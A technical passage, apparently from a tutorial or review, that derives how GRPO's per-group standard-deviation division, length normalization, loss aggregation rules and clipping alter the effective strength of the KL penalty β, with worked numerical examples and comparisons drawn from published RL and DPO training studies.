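where σ_group is the standard deviation in the sampled group. For very large groups this reduces to βσ. For groups of eight it gives 0.54β at p = 0.5, 0.43β at p = 0.9 and 0.38β at p = 0.99, while the large-group formula gives 0.50β, 0.30β and 0.10β. As p approaches 1, the coefficient levels off at β/√(G−1), which is 0.38β for groups of 8 and 0.13β for groups of 64. The anchor does weaken on mastered prompts, then, but the unanimous groups limit how far, and a larger group size weakens it more. Two runs with the same β and different group sizes do not have the same regularization.

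Subtracting the mean alone has a small effect of this kind. Each response is part of the average it is compared with, which multiplies the expected reward gradient by 1 − 1/G. Bay and Yearick point out that the learning rate can absorb this constant. This works when the reward is the only term, but a separate KL term isn't scaled down. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the effective KL coefficient is therefore β·G/(G−1), or 1.14β for groups of eight.

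Some developers discard unanimous groups and sample replacements. This step is called "dynamic sampling" in DAPO, another GRPO variant. In a run with a KL loss, it also removes the penalty from those prompts, where no reward gradient opposed it. The penalty then applies only in mixed groups, where its effective coefficient relative to the reward is βσ_group.

### The 20% example, with and without the division

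In the earlier problem, the reference model succeeds with probability 0.2. With β = 0.5 and the k3 penalty in the loss, training reaches equilibrium where the penalty's gradient with respect to the log-odds, β(p − 0.2), equals the reward's gradient.

Without dividing by the standard deviation, the reward's gradient is p(1−p), and the resting point is the 65% found earlier. At p = 0.653, the reward's gradient and the KL penalty's gradient are both 0.227.

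With the division, the reward's gradient is √(p(1−p)), so the condition becomes 0.5(p − 0.2) = √(p(1−p)). Vojnovic and Yun solve the general case:

p = [1 + 2β²p_ref + √(1 + 4β²p_ref(1−p_ref))] / (2(1+β²)),

where p_ref is the reference's success rate. Here that is (1 + 0.1 + √1.16)/2.5 ≈ 0.871. The left side is then 0.5 × 0.671 = 0.335, and the right side is √(0.871 × 0.129) = 0.335.

At the resting point σ is 0.335, so the effective coefficient is about 0.17. Setting β = 0.17 in a run without the division would also give an accuracy of about 87%. But the effective coefficient began at 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, rose to 0.25 as accuracy passed 50%, and then fell to about 0.17, so no single value of β in a run without the division would reproduce the whole path.

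The resting point depends on group size as well. Using the average balance from above:

| Responses per group | Accuracy without the division | Accuracy with the division |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Very large | 0.65 | 0.87 |

In groups of two, the only nonzero standard deviation is 0.5, so dividing by it doubles every nonzero advantage. This cancels the halving caused by subtracting the mean, so the effective coefficient is β.

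The gap is wider at the values of β that people use in practice. With β = 0.04 and large groups, the error rate at rest is 3.2% without the division and 0.10% with it. The error rate is roughly proportional to β without the division and to β² with it. Vojnovic and Yun also show that, with the division, accuracy at rest is at least 1/(1+β²) for any nonzero reference success rate. For β = 0.04, this means an error rate of at most 0.16%, even on a problem that the reference solves once in a million attempts. This bound describes where training would end if it ran long enough and sampled the correct answer often enough, which would not happen on such a problem.

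### With the exact reverse KL, the resting point can disappear

The forward-KL penalty at least gives the example a resting point below certainty. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyzes the same division with a true KL(π_θ‖π_ref) penalty and no clipping. Training proceeds in rounds. Each round takes the success rate pₙ₋₁ from the round before, uses it to compute the advantages, and moves to the best policy for those advantages. The result is

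log-odds(pₙ) = log-odds(p_ref) + 1 / (β·√(pₙ₋₁(1−pₙ₋₁) + δ)),

where δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This is the exponential tilt of the plain objective with βσ in place of β.

In the example, the first round has σ = 0.4, so the log-odds rise by 1/(0.5 × 0.4) = 5 and accuracy rises from 20% to 97%. At that accuracy σ is only 0.16, so the next round adds 12.5 to the reference's log-odds instead of 5, and the error rate drops to about one in 70,000. This makes σ smaller again, and accuracy is effectively 100% after the following round. With the same β, the plain objective stops at 65% accuracy.

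Vojnovic and Yun also find that, with this combination, the only optimum is a success probability of 1 if β is small enough. For a reference success rate of 0.2, solving their condition gives a threshold near β = 0.9. Mroueh derives a further condition for a resting point to be stable, which amounts to β > |2p − 1| / (2√(p(1−p))) when δ is negligible. At β = 0.04, this holds only for success rates between 48% and 52%, apart from points very close to 0 or 1. If a model trained under these rules settles at 80% or 90%, the penalty is therefore unlikely to be the cause.

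Without the division, the two KL directions gave the same accuracy at β = 0.5. With it, forward KL gives 87% and reverse KL gives 100%. The reverse-KL pull fades as wrong answers disappear, unlike the forward-KL pull, and the division makes the reward fade more slowly than the reverse-KL pull does. Replacing k3 with a gradient-correct reverse-KL loss, as the previous derivations might suggest, would therefore weaken the KL pull on mastered prompts unless β were also raised or the division removed.

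Real training takes small steps and doesn't jump to each round's optimum. Mroueh trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on grade-school math problems with β = 0.1, and average success on test problems rose from 21% to 37.5% over one pass through the data. The success rate reached 100% on some prompts, oscillated on others, and barely changed on prompts that the reference never solved. This pattern across prompts resembles the recursion, but average success stayed far below 100%.

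### Putting the penalty in the reward

Now subtract the penalty first and normalize afterward. Let Kᵢ be the total log-ratio of response i, summed over its tokens. Its shaped reward is r̃ᵢ = rᵢ − β·Kᵢ, and its advantage is

Ãᵢ = (r̃ᵢ − mean(r̃)) / std(r̃).

Suppose that every response in the group has the same task reward. That reward drops out when the mean is subtracted, leaving −β(Kᵢ − mean(K)) in the numerator. The standard deviation of the shaped rewards is β·std(K). Therefore

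Ãᵢ = −(Kᵢ − mean(K)) / std(K),

and β has cancelled. The only trace of it is in the small constant that code adds to the denominator, which matters only when β·std(K) is comparably small.

For example, suppose four correct responses have total log-ratios of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 nats. With β = 0.04, their KL penalties range from 0.076 to 0.084, and their advantages before the division are 0.004, 0, 0 and −0.004. Dividing by the standard deviation increases these more than 350-fold, to 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The nonzero advantages are then larger than the ±1 that correct and incorrect responses get in a group with half of each. Setting β to 0.0004 would give the same normalized advantages.

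On average, this push still lowers KL(π_θ‖π_ref), but with a weight of 1/std(K) instead of the configured β. As the model gets closer to the reference, the log-ratios become more alike, so std(K) shrinks and the weight grows. The push therefore stays at about the same strength until the log-ratios are almost identical, instead of fading to nothing near the reference as an ordinary penalty does. In a dataset like Big-Math with eight responses per prompt, the push applies to nearly half of the groups, and to more of them as training succeeds.

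With a KL loss, the penalty is also the only source of gradient in a unanimous group, but that gradient is still proportional to β, so a small coefficient gives a small gradient.

Mixed groups behave better. The division scales the task reward and the penalty equally, so on average the update for one prompt is

(1/σ̃)·∇(E[r] − β·KL(π_θ‖π_ref)),

with σ̃ the standard deviation of the shaped rewards. The balance inside the brackets is that of the plain objective, with β unchanged. Here the division only changes how much each prompt counts.

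Even so, dividing by σ̃ causes trouble near the end of training. Yao and colleagues note that at the optimum of the plain objective, r − β·log(π*/π_ref) is the same for every response to a prompt. In the 20% example with β = 0.5, the optimum is 65%. A correct answer then has a shaped reward of 1 − 0.5·log(0.65/0.2) ≈ 0.41, and a wrong one has 0 − 0.5·log(0.35/0.8) ≈ 0.41. So σ̃ goes to zero as the policy approaches the optimum, and the division scales whatever differences remain up to unit size. The optimum is still correct, but the updates do not shrink as the policy approaches it. Yao and colleagues' training runs with this setup collapsed.

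### The arcsine argument against merging them

Yao and colleagues offer a more general reason to keep the penalty out of the normalization. For right-or-wrong rewards, the average reward gradient under GRPO is

∇p / √(p(1−p)) = ∇[2·arcsin√p],

since the derivative of 2·arcsin√p with respect to p is 1/√(p(1−p)). GRPO thus maximizes the arcsine expression, where the plain objective has the success rate p. The arcsine curve is steepest near 0 and 1, so a gain from 98% to 99% counts for more than a gain from 50% to 51%. By this account, GRPO with a correct KL gradient added after normalization maximizes

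2·arcsin√p − β·KL(π_θ‖π_ref).

The factor 1/√(p(1−p)) belongs to the reward alone. If the penalty goes into the reward first, the same division multiplies the KL gradient as well, by an amount that varies from prompt to prompt. The divisor also changes, because the variance of the shaped reward is

σ̃² = p(1−p) − 2β·Cov(r, K) + β²·Var(K).

So β now also affects the scale of the task reward. Yao and colleagues conclude that reward and penalty can be merged before normalization only if the utility is a linear function of p, and the arcsine is not linear.

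The algebra is right, but whether merging is incorrect depends on the goal. Merging distorts the arcsine objective with an unscaled KL term. If the goal is instead the plain objective, merging preserves the balance between reward and KL within each mixed group, while a separate penalty has the wrong coefficient, βσ. Yao and colleagues add the penalty after normalization, which prevents β from cancelling in unanimous groups but leaves the factor σ in the coefficient. The stronger objection to merging is that, in practice, the divisor can approach zero while the KL differences are still in the numerator.

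### Group, batch or no normalization

Some implementations divide by a standard deviation computed over the whole batch. All prompts then share one divisor, so they have the same effective coefficient. If half the prompts in a batch have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.99, with large groups and rewards centered within each group, the batch standard deviation is √((0.25 + 0.0099)/2) ≈ 0.36.

| Divisor | Effective coefficient at p = 0.5 | Effective coefficient at p = 0.99 | Effect of multiplying all rewards by 10 |
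|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's σ | 0.50β | 0.10β | None |
| The batch's σ | 0.36β | 0.36β | None |
| None | β | β | Penalty ten times weaker |

Dividing advantages by the batch standard deviation gives every prompt the same KL coefficient, but that coefficient still changes during training. When the whole batch reaches p = 0.99, it has fallen to 0.10β. The penalty is then less than a third as strong relative to the reward as it was in the mixed batch, even though β is unchanged.

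If the penalty is in the reward, dividing by a batch-wide standard deviation has a clear benefit. In the group of four correct responses, dividing the KL differences by the batch-wide value of 0.36 would give advantages of about ±0.011, whereas dividing by the group's own standard deviation gave ±1.41. With the batch-wide divisor, β cancels only if all responses within each group get the same task reward.

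Without the division, β has the same meaning as in the plain objective, apart from the factor G/(G−1), but it has to suit the scale of the rewards.

### The case for dividing

Dividing advantages by their standard deviation σ is useful when the reward comes from a learned model. Reward models have no natural unit, and two trained on the same preferences can differ in scale by a large factor. Dividing by σ lets the same KL coefficient β work for both. A checker that returns 0 or 1 already has a fixed unit, so this reason for dividing doesn't apply.

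Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, give a reason to divide by σ that does apply to such checkers. The division acts as an adaptive step size. Gradient ascent can safely take longer steps where the objective curves less. In a simplified model, where the log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from normalization and each question has one correct answer, they prove that the curvature of a prompt's success rate p is at most a constant times p(1−p). The objective therefore curves little for prompts that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails, and dividing by σ gives these prompts longer steps. If gradients from different prompts are also orthogonal, dividing by σ improves their convergence bound whenever σ, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4.

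Their measurements support this in part. Estimated curvature and reward variance correlated at about 0.41 when measured at the same point in training, and almost not at all when measured at different points. On grade-school math with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, dividing by each group's σ beat both batch normalization and no normalization. Its lead over no normalization reached about 3 percentage points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones by step 300, then narrowed. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems, the three schemes ended within one standard deviation of each other across seeds. The original order reappeared on a harder training set, though in a single run. Gradients from different prompts were nearly orthogonal at the start of training but became less so over time.

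Bay and Yearick's simulation is consistent with this. After 150 steps with groups of eight, the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start reached an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it.

Ge and colleagues set β to zero, and Bay and Yearick leave the KL penalty out of their analysis. Without a penalty, the reward gradient is the whole gradient, so dividing it by σ only changes the step size for that prompt. With a KL loss, the same division also changes the balance between reward and penalty, because the penalty is not divided. To adapt the step size without changing that balance, the code would have to divide the KL term by σ too, which means using a nominal coefficient of β/σ in the loss. This coefficient is about ten times β at p = 0.99 and undefined in a unanimous group, where σ is zero. Those groups would need a separate rule, such as a lower limit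 on σ or a divisor taken from the whole batch.

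## Derivations: length normalization and loss aggregation

GRPO divides advantages by σ and also divides each response's loss by the response's length. This length normalization is part of loss aggregation, the step that combines thousands of per-token losses into a single number. It normally scales the reward term and the KL penalty by the same factor. Their balance changes when the two terms are averaged differently, when the code sums the penalty over a response inside the reward, or when gradients from different responses cancel.

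### Three ways to average

Write ℓᵢₜ for the loss on token t of response i, and B for the number of responses in the batch. Lambert sets out three rules:

per-response average (standard GRPO): (1/B) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ ℓᵢₜ

token average (DAPO): Σᵢ Σₜ ℓᵢₜ / Σᵢ |oᵢ|

fixed divisor (Dr. GRPO): (1/B) Σᵢ (1/L_max) Σₜ ℓᵢₜ

L_max is a constant, usually the maximum number of tokens that the model may generate. Take a batch of two responses, one with 100 tokens and one with 900, and a maximum of 4,000:

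| Rule | Weight of each token in the short response | Weight of each token in the long response | Share of total weight, short / long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-response average | 1/200 | 1/1,800 | 50% / 50% |
| Token average | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 | 10% / 90% |
| Fixed divisor | 1/8,000 | 1/8,000 | 10% / 90% |

Within this batch, the token average and the fixed divisor differ only by a factor of 8. This factor changes across batches because the token average gives each token less weight when responses get longer.

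When a batch is too large for memory, training software processes it in pieces and adds up the gradients. This can change the averaging rule from the one written in the code, and Lambert warns that it can flip the balance between short and long responses. If each of the two responses above is processed alone, its loss is divided by its own token count, and the token average becomes a per-response average. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open post-training recipe, avoids the problem in supervised fine-tuning by summing the token losses without dividing them and adjusting the learning rate.

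### A shared average leaves the ratio unchanged

Let wᵢₜ be the weight that a rule gives to a token. If reward and penalty share the average, the objective is

Σᵢ Σₜ wᵢₜ·(ρᵢₜ·Aᵢ − β·Dᵢₜ),

leaving out the clip. The weight multiplies both terms, so the effective coefficient on the token is β under all three rules. GRPO has this form in *DeepSeekMath*. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback*, also put the reward loss and a k3 penalty inside one average when they train diffusion language models.

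The averaging rule still determines which responses the penalty pulls most strongly toward the reference. Suppose the average penalty Dᵢₜ is 0.001 in the short response and 0.01 in the long one. The per-response average gives (0.001 + 0.01)/2 = 0.0055. The token average gives 0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.0091, which is 65% more. All tokens share the parameters θ, so the long response's drift influences the update more under the token average.

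In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a model to choose between brief and extended reasoning. They used a token average because a per-response average would have given weaker reward gradients to tokens in the extended mode, which handles the hardest problems. They used no KL penalty (β = 0), but a penalty inside a per-response average would also have constrained those tokens the least.

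### Reward and penalty averaged differently

Suppose a developer adopts the fixed divisor of 4,000 for the reward loss but leaves the penalty as an average over the tokens actually generated. In the two-response batch, each reward term then has a weight of 1/8,000 and each penalty term has a weight of 1/1,000. The responses average 500 tokens, and 4,000/500 = 8, so the effective coefficient is 8β. Other combinations make it depend on the response:

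| Average for the reward loss | Average for the penalty | Effective coefficient, short response | Effective coefficient, long response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rule | The same rule | β | β |
| Fixed divisor | Token average | 8β | 8β |
| Fixed divisor | Per-response average | 40β | 4.4β |
| Token average | Per-response average | 5β | 0.56β |
| Per-response average | Token average | 0.2β | 1.8β |

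The factor of 8 can also change with response length and the generation limit. If the average response grows from 500 to 2,000 tokens during training, the factor falls to 2, and the KL penalty becomes three quarters weaker relative to the reward. Raising the generation limit from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens makes the penalty four times stronger if the divisor increases in proportion.

Adding a penalty to an existing loss can easily create such a mismatch. *ENIGMA* (2025) describes a run with the training library TRL, whose Dr. GRPO option divides by the maximum completion length and whose KL penalty is off by default. A separate penalty added to such a loss needs the same constant divisor. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) adds a per-response average of k3 penalties to a GRPO loss, with a stronger teacher model as the reference. This matches a reward loss that uses GRPO's standard per-response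 average. Switching only the reward loss to a token average would produce the case in the fourth row of the table. Subtracting β·Dᵢₜ from each token's reward term before averaging avoids the mismatch.

### A penalty summed in the reward

A KL penalty inside the reward can't be averaged separately, because the code has already merged the two terms, but it depends on length in another way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the usual setup, in which the reward model's score is added at the end of the response and every token gets its own KL penalty. The total penalty for a response is therefore β times the sum of its tokens' log-ratios.

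With an average log-ratio of 0.01 nats per token and β = 0.05, the cost is:

| | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Total log-ratio | 1 nat | 10 nats |
| Penalty | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Reward after penalty, correct answer | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Reward after penalty, wrong answer | −0.05 | −0.50 |

If a group consists of these four responses, the mean is 0.225. Before division by the standard deviation, the correct answers have advantages of 0.725 and 0.275, and the wrong ones have −0.275 and −0.725. The shorter answer in each pair has an advantage 0.45 higher than the longer one, almost half of the 1 that correctness adds. At 2,000 tokens the penalty would reach 1 and cancel the reward for a correct answer.

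*Distill Where the Student Goes* expresses the summed penalty as the response length L times the mean penalty, so a fixed β on the sum has the strength of βL on the mean. If responses become ten times longer during training and the drift per token stays the same, the penalty per response also becomes ten times larger. The summed penalty can therefore favor short outputs. A penalty in the loss does not create this pressure, because it omits each token's effect on later tokens.

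### Centered advantages cancel, penalties accumulate

The ratio on a single token also differs from the ratio in the whole update, which sums gradients from many responses. Advantages in a group sum to zero, so reward gradients have mixed signs and partly cancel. The k3 penalty is never negative, so its values can't cancel, and its gradients add up where responses share the same text.

Suppose the short response above is correct (advantage 1), the long one is wrong (advantage −1), and both begin with the same token. Under the token average or the fixed divisor, the two reward gradients on that token are equal and opposite, so they cancel. The two penalty gradients are identical because the context and the token are the same. The net gradient on that token therefore comes entirely from the penalty, even though the reward term is much larger than the penalty in each response separately.

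This cancellation is desirable because keeping an opening away from the reference gains no reward if the opening doesn't affect the score. The per-response average disturbs the cancellation by weighting the shared token by 1/200 in one response and 1/1,800 in the other. The reward term then has a net push of 1/200 − 1/1,800 = 0.0044 toward the shared token. If training has made the token more likely than under the reference and β = 0.04, the k3 penalty pulls back with less than 0.04 × (1/200 + 1/1,800) = 0.00022, about a twentieth of that push. If the opening affects neither length nor correctness, the net push averages out over many groups, but in a single update it can easily exceed the penalty's pull.

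Equal token weights also have a drawback, according to *Balanced Aggregation* (2026): the balance between correct and wrong responses depends on their lengths. In this example, the wrong response has nine times the total weight of the correct one. The per-response average gives the two equal weight, but only by giving every response the same weight regardless of length.

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) considers the length effect minor in GRPO because positive and negative contributions roughly balance within a step. It finds a larger effect in GSPO, a variant that computes one probability ratio for the whole response and clips many more tokens. Even if the balancing argument is right for the reward, it does not apply to the KL penalty, which has no negative contributions to offset a change in the weights.

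Cancellation also makes logged losses a poor guide to the strength of the penalty. Right after sampling, when ρ = 1, the per-response average of the reward loss is zero in every group because the advantages sum to zero, but its gradient can still be large. The KL loss is positive as soon as the model differs from the reference, so the logged KL loss may be far larger than the reward loss even when the penalty barely affects training.

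### Dr. GRPO and the length bias

Liu and colleagues removed the division by length because of its effect on the reward. For a whole response, ignoring clipping, GRPO's reward gradient is proportional to

(A/|o|)·∇log π_θ(o|x),

which is what an ordinary policy gradient would give if the advantage were A/|o|. A correct answer with an advantage of 1 counts as 0.01 at 100 tokens and 0.0011 at 900. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 counts as −0.01 and −0.0011. GRPO therefore favors short responses among correct ones and long responses among wrong ones.

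Many researchers had interpreted the steady growth of responses in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained with reinforcement learning directly from a pretrained base, as a sign of emerging reasoning ability. Liu and colleagues argue that the bias may account for part of the growth. They found the same division by response length in five open-source PPO implementations, although PPO's formula does not contain it. They suspect that it came from pretraining code, which packs text into contexts of a fixed length, so that averaging over tokens means dividing by a constant. They fix the bias by dividing by a constant in reinforcement learning too. The choice of constant affects only the size of the gradient.

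"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training: A Critical Perspective" compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using competition mathematics questions and a reward of 1 or 0. Under both methods, responses became longer as the reward rose. With GRPO they kept growing after the reward began to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and accuracy stayed about the same. A Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining showed a similar difference in length. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with Dr. GRPO averaged 51.4% on the benchmarks, against 46.6% and 48.0% for two other models of that size. Those models used different training recipes, so the gap is little evidence about the effect of the averaging rule.

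The direct comparison is also limited because Dr. GRPO drops the division by σ at the same time. β was zero in all of these runs, so none of them tests the KL penalty.

Liu and colleagues' own measurements also leave some doubt about whether the length bias affected R1-Zero. The bias should have raised the ratio of wrong-answer length to correct-answer length, but reinforcement learning left that ratio almost unchanged. In the base model, wrong answers averaged 1,039 characters and correct ones 621, a ratio of 1.67. In R1-Zero, the averages were 8,206 and 4,965, a ratio of 1.65. The comparison is rough, because training had corrected most of the earlier mistakes and the remaining ones probably came from harder problems, which tend to need longer answers.

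Other work offers more support for this mechanism than for its importance to accuracy. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) gives the same account of the bias and reports that training on both correct and incorrect responses produced longer outputs than training on correct responses alone. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on correct responses with training on incorrect ones, then repeated the comparison with Dr. GRPO's correction and found the same performance trends.

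Dr. GRPO removes the bias, but its gradients are noisier, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* notes. To reduce that noise, *VL Norm* (2025) treats each response's gradient as a separate measurement of the same true gradient and chooses the weights that minimize variance without adding bias. An exponent α sets how the weights depend on length, with α = 0 giving Dr. GRPO's rule and α = 1 the lowest variance. For mathematics, α = 0.75 worked better than α = 1, possibly because it makes more use of long responses. A KL term would need the same weights as the reward, or the mismatch described above would return.

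### Length-normalized DPO

The effect of length on β is easiest to see in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without sampling new ones. It starts from the optimum of the plain objective, solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β·log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x).

Z(x) cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. If K₊ and K₋ are the total log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses, the loss is

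−log logistic(β·K₊ − β·K₋),

where the logistic function turns the difference into a probability. DPO has no separate KL term, but β keeps its meaning from the plain objective. Length-normalized DPO divides each log-ratio by its response's length:

−log logistic((β/|y₊|)·K₊ − (β/|y₋|)·K₋).

The coefficient on a response is now β divided by the response's length. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) motivates this normalization by noting that total log-ratios tend to grow with length, so plain DPO often favors needlessly long responses.

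*Tulu 3* used β = 5 with this loss for its final 8- and 70-billion-parameter models. Its test of plain DPO used 0.1. The normalized setting looks 50 times stronger, but for any response longer than 50 tokens it is weaker:

| Response length | Coefficient with β = 5 after dividing by length | Relative to plain DPO at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.1 | Equal |
| 100 tokens | 0.05 | Half |
| 500 tokens | 0.01 | One tenth |
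| 1,000 tokens | 0.005 | One twentieth |

The tuning runs started from an early checkpoint with an average score of 55.7. Plain DPO scored 55.2 after three passes through the data. The normalized loss scored 57.3 with β = 5, but after a single pass. With three passes and the same learning rate as plain DPO, it scored 46.8, 53.4, 55.2 and 55.7 at β = 2, 5, 10 and 15. The evidence that normalization helps is therefore weak, because the best run also trained for less time. The rise in score with β fits the table, since even β = 2 gives a 500-token response a coefficient of only 0.004.

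*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) converts between the two scales by averaging the two response lengths in each training pair, taking the median over all pairs, and multiplying the ordinary coefficient of 0.05 by that median. If the median were 400 tokens, the normalized β would be 20. The two versions give the same reward difference when both responses have the median length. For a pair with responses of 100 and 900 tokens, dividing 20 by each length would give coefficients of 0.2 and 0.022, and no single β in plain DPO matches both.

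*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) also notes that normalization weakens the KL constraint, and raises β to 2.0 to compensate. Its normalized variant still did clearly worse on two chat benchmarks. Weak regularization may have contributed, since dividing 2.0 by the length of a 200-token response gives a coefficient of only 0.01. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small language model, uses β = 5, as *Tulu 3* did, and explains that it divides by length to keep length from counting as quality.

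A smaller β can itself lead to longer answers. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) trained plain DPO models with β at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05 on two datasets and sampled 256 answers from each model. Average length rose as β fell, and the answers were longer than both the preferred and the rejected responses in the data. Length normalization removes the extra margin that a response gains from having more tokens, but it also weakens regularization toward the reference model, most of all on long responses.

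Solving the normalized loss for the log-ratio makes the change of constraint explicit. At the optimum,

K/|y| = (r + c)/β,

where c is the same for every response to a prompt. If r + c = 0.05 and β = 5, the log-ratio is 0.01 nats per token at any length, which means 1 nat for 100 tokens and 10 nats for 1,000. Plain DPO with β = 0.05 would give 1 nat in both cases. For a given reward, then, plain DPO fixes the total change in a response's log-probability, while the normalized version fixes the change per token.

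### When the penalty should grow with length

In the plain objective, the KL divergence is the expected sum of the log-ratios of all the tokens in a response, so the penalty should be a sum over tokens. A response with ten times as many tokens and the same average log-ratio per token should receive ten times the penalty. The exponential tilt and plain DPO both depend on this sum.

Guarantees about behavior also depend on the total KL over a response. For any score between 0 and 1, the averages under the trained model and the reference differ by at most √(KL/2), where KL is this total. At 0.01 nats per token, the limit is 0.71 for 100-token responses and 1 for 200-token responses. A limit of 1 is no constraint, because scores between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than that. Readers of a training log therefore need the response length as well as the per-token KL to judge how much whole responses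 could have changed.

A summed penalty can exceed the reward when a solution is long. At the earlier settings, a 10,000-token solution would have a penalty of 5, five times the reward for a correct answer. *Distill Where the Student Goes* uses a mean penalty so that β does not depend on output length. But putting the mean in the reward encourages padding, because extra tokens on which the two models agree lower the mean. For example, a response with a total KL of 10 nats over 1,000 tokens has a mean of 0.01. Adding 1,000 tokens on which the models agree halves the mean but leaves the total at 10. *Distill Where the Student Goes* avoids this incentive by putting the mean in the loss.

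GRPO divides both the reward term and the penalty by |o|, so the division does not turn a summed penalty into a mean penalty relative to the reward. Suppose instead that an objective subtracts β times the mean penalty from an undivided reward. In a 1,000-token response, the penalty on each token then has a coefficient of β/1,000 relative to the reward. If GRPO code also averages the reward loss over the tokens, that coefficient becomes β. Using a β derived from the written objective in such code would make the penalty 1,000 times stronger than intended on that response.

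## Derivations: clipping and the optimizer

Averaging rules usually scale the reward and penalty terms together, but when the KL penalty is in the loss, clipping removes gradient only from the reward term. The optimizer then uses the combined gradient to update the model's parameters, and its rescaling can also change the effect of β.

### What the clip does to one token

For a single token, the clipped reward term in PPO and GRPO is

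min( ρ·A , clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A ),

where ρ is again the ratio of current to old probability. Take ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage. As long as ρ is at most 1.2, the min returns ρ·A, whose gradient is ρ·A·∇log π_θ. Above 1.2 it returns 1.2·A, which is a constant, so the gradient is zero. With a negative advantage, the gradient disappears when ρ falls below 0.8.

| | ρ below 0.8 | ρ from 0.8 to 1.2 | ρ above 1.2 |
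|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Reward gradient acts | Acts | Zero |
| Negative advantage | Zero | Acts | Reward gradient acts |

The clip removes the incentive to move ρ further outside the range, but it does not pull ρ back. One large step can take ρ from 1 to 3 before the clip has any effect. Clipping therefore sets no hard limit on an update, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) and *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) point out. It also covers only the tokens in the batch. According to *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), ρ may drift outside the range for tokens that the model did not sample.

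On the first update after sampling, the current and old policies are the same, so ρ = 1 and the clip does nothing. Clipping starts to matter when a run makes several updates per batch. For example, *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu et al., 2025) splits each batch into four parts and updates on each in turn, so the last three updates use responses from a slightly outdated model.

Inside the clipping range, the ratio ρ still slightly changes the balance between the reward gradient and the KL penalty. The code multiplies the reward gradient by ρ but not the standard GRPO penalty, so the token's effective KL coefficient is β/ρ. When the advantage is positive, this coefficient stays at or above 0.83β until clipping removes the reward gradient. ρ has no upper limit when the advantage is negative, so the coefficient can fall further, reaching 0.2β at ρ = 5.

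### The limit resets with every batch

After each batch, the code replaces the old policy with the current model, so every ratio returns to 1. A token whose probability rises by 20% in one batch may therefore rise by another 20% in the next.

| Batches | Largest total factor at 20% per batch | Log-ratio to the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 1.8 |
| 38 | 1,020 | 6.9 |
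| 100 | 83 million | 18.2 |

A token with a reference probability of one in a thousand could become nearly certain in 38 batches without exceeding the clipping limit. Few tokens rise this steadily, and no probability can exceed 1. But the limit permits an increase by a factor of 83 million over 100 batches, so it does not effectively restrict the distance from the reference. A KL penalty compares the model with the same frozen copy throughout, so it measures the accumulated change. After an increase of that size, the k2 pull on a token would be 18.2, while the k3 pull would still be below 1.

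The clip is also a poor measure of movement within a single batch. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts from the total variation distance between the old and current next-token distributions, which is half the average of |ρ − 1|. The clip uses only one sample of that average. A token whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 has a ratio of 100 and loses its gradient, while one that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.81 and keeps it. If the other tokens keep their relative proportions, the first change amounts to a KL divergence of 0.0036 nats from the old policy and the second to 0.43 nats, so the clip allows a change about 120 times larger than the one it stops.

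### A penalty that acts alone

With the k3 penalty in the loss, the total weight on ∇log π_θ for a token is

c·ρ·A − β·(1 − u),

where u = π_ref/π_θ as before, and c is 0 if the clip has removed the reward gradient and 1 otherwise. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* and Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learn from the Gap*, both write the gradient with the switch on the reward term only.

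Suppose a correct response has an advantage of 2, β is 0.04, and one of its tokens is ten times as likely as under the reference. At ρ = 1.19, the reward contributes 2.38 to the token's gradient weight and the penalty contributes −0.036, so the reward is 66 times as strong. At ρ = 1.21, which is above the clipping threshold of 1.2, the reward contributes nothing, leaving only the penalty's −0.036. The effective KL coefficient on this token has gone from roughly β to infinity, although the penalty is no stronger than before. If the penalty brings ρ back under 1.2, the reward gradient returns at full strength.

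The penalty does not always oppose the movement that triggered the clip. For example, a token might have probability 0.1 under the reference, 0.01 under the old policy and 0.0125 under the current policy. Its ratio to the old policy is 1.25, so a positive advantage no longer pushes its probability up. But u = 8, so the penalty contributes −0.04 × (1 − 8) = +0.28, which still raises the probability and moves the model away from the old policy, further past the clip boundary.

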